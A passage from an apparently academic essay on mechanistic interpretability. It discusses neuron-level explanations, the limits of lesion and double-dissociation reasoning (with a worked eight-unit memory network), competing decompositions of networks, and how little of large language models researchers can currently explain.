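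Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, support part of Cammarata's case in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", which is part of both answers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

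Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had measured only one model. inneratom-ai repeated part of their test on 23 models. With the same 2.9% rise in error allowed, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each word or fragment, and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many, so a smaller share can mean a longer explanation.

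This work weakens the claim that the units of connectionist networks have no separate functions. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, one of Cammarata's examples, resembles the word units in McClelland and Rumelhart's reading model, except that nobody built it in. But a mechanistic explanation has to show how neurons work together to produce an answer, as well as what each one responds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by tracing circuits directly through neurons.

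The results for neurons are compatible with Saha and colleagues' finding that grammar and meaning can't be separated by units. Saha and colleagues mostly analysed the numbers that a language model passes from one layer to the next, while Cammarata studied hidden units inside the layers. An activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with those units. This effect is much weaker for the numbers passed between layers.

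### What a double dissociation can show

In most of these experiments, researchers infer what a part does from what happens when they damage it. In 1996 David Plaut and colleagues cast doubt on this inference with a model of reading, in which a single network could produce a double dissociation. Psychologists had often taken such results as evidence of two separate routes in the mind. Bechtel accepted that a double dissociation alone doesn't establish totally separate pathways, but he replied that these networks produce one because their regions do different things, so damage in different places causes different deficits.

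Plaut and Shallice's earlier networks for deep dyslexia fit this reply well. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning made the networks worse at abstract words than at concrete ones. Severe damage to the "clean-up" units, which help the network settle into an exact meaning, had the opposite effect. The two parts have different functions, but neither is specialized for abstract or concrete words. Like Gregory's resistor, which is not a hum-suppressor, each part does something other than what the effect of damaging it suggests.

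However, Bechtel's reply doesn't cover every case. The eight-unit memory network is a counterexample. Recall that it stores the patterns A (`++++----`), B (`++--++--`) and C (`+-+-+-+-`), and that when intact it can correct an error in any single unit. Silencing pairs of units produces the following results:

| Units silenced | Errors corrected in A | Errors corrected in B | Errors corrected in C |
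|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 3 and 7 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Silencing units 1 and 2 eliminates error correction for C but leaves most of it for A, and silencing units 3 and 7 does the reverse. The intended drops are both 100% and the unintended ones are both 33%, so Saha and colleagues' index would be 0.67, higher than any score for their tanh networks.

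Yet units 1 and 2 are not a component dedicated to C. Silencing them together damages C because they have the same value as each other in A and in B, but different values in C. When the network is in C, silencing them reduces the support for each of the other six units by 2, which is exactly the margin each needs to correct an error in itself. In A and B, the effects cancel for four of those units and fall on the other two. Silencing unit 1 with unit 3 instead damages B. So the pattern that unit 1 appears to serve depends on which other unit is silenced.

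Someone who tested only two of these pairs could easily conclude that the network has one module for A and another for C. Testing the same unit in several combinations would correct the mistake. More generally, a part with a stable job should have similar effects in different contexts, and an account of that job should predict the results of new interventions. The account of the addition network meets this standard well, because it predicts how every pair of numbers will combine. Saha and colleagues' subspaces meet it fairly well, since the effects held in ten separately trained networks and disappeared in the controls, but nobody has yet tested them in such varied conditions.

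### More than one way to divide a network

Even careful experiments may support several ways of dividing a network into parts. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions such as "one or the other but not both" and checked every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that each circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the usual tests for matching what the network did. If explanations aren't unique in networks this small, there is little reason to expect them to be unique in large ones.

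Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem on a larger scale. When researchers enlarge an autoencoder's dictionary, one item often splits into several more specific ones, and they have no principled way to choose a size. Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also score well on common measures, so a good score alone isn't proof of a mechanism. Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe a layer's activity as sparsely as the dictionaries do. Using few items therefore isn't enough to show that an explanation is the correct one.

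Williams and colleagues think the search for one true decomposition is a mistake. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real division of an animal, and a mechanism at one level may be a single component at the next. In their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and the best choice may depend on whether they want to control a model's outputs or find out how it generalises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more realist, arguing that networks contain explanations researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is a well-defined question.

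These views are less opposed than they look. If two ways of dividing a network predict the same result for every intervention, both can be faithful to it, just as two different maps can be faithful to the same town. If one division predicts that a change will affect only grammar and the other predicts that it will also affect meaning, an experiment can show that at least one of them is wrong. Many of the competing explanations that Méloux and colleagues found fit the tests run so far but might differ on others, so more varied tests would eliminate some of them.

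Non-uniqueness is therefore a serious problem for claims that one particular part of the network performs a given function, but a smaller problem for mechanistic explanation in general. For example, the explanation that a network adds by turning angles can be true even if there are several good ways to divide up the units that do the adding.

### How much of a large model anyone can explain

The addition network had one task and a few hundred hidden units. For large language models, the successes so far are much narrower. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) conclude that most research addresses only parts of reverse-engineering a network, such as locating one feature or finding the circuit for one task.

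In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers, including how it chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing, because the researchers worked with a simplified replacement for it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor*.

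Hilton's figure and the figures from Goodfire are compatible because they measure different things. Someone could have good one-line descriptions of 90% of a model's neurons and still be unable to say how thousands of them combine to produce a particular answer. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure how much of a network an explanation covers, so it is hard to tell how fast the field is progressing.

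Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now concentrates more on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons include recent cases of unwanted behaviour and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. These are reasons for wanting useful answers soon, so the change is only weak evidence about whether a full decomposition is possible.
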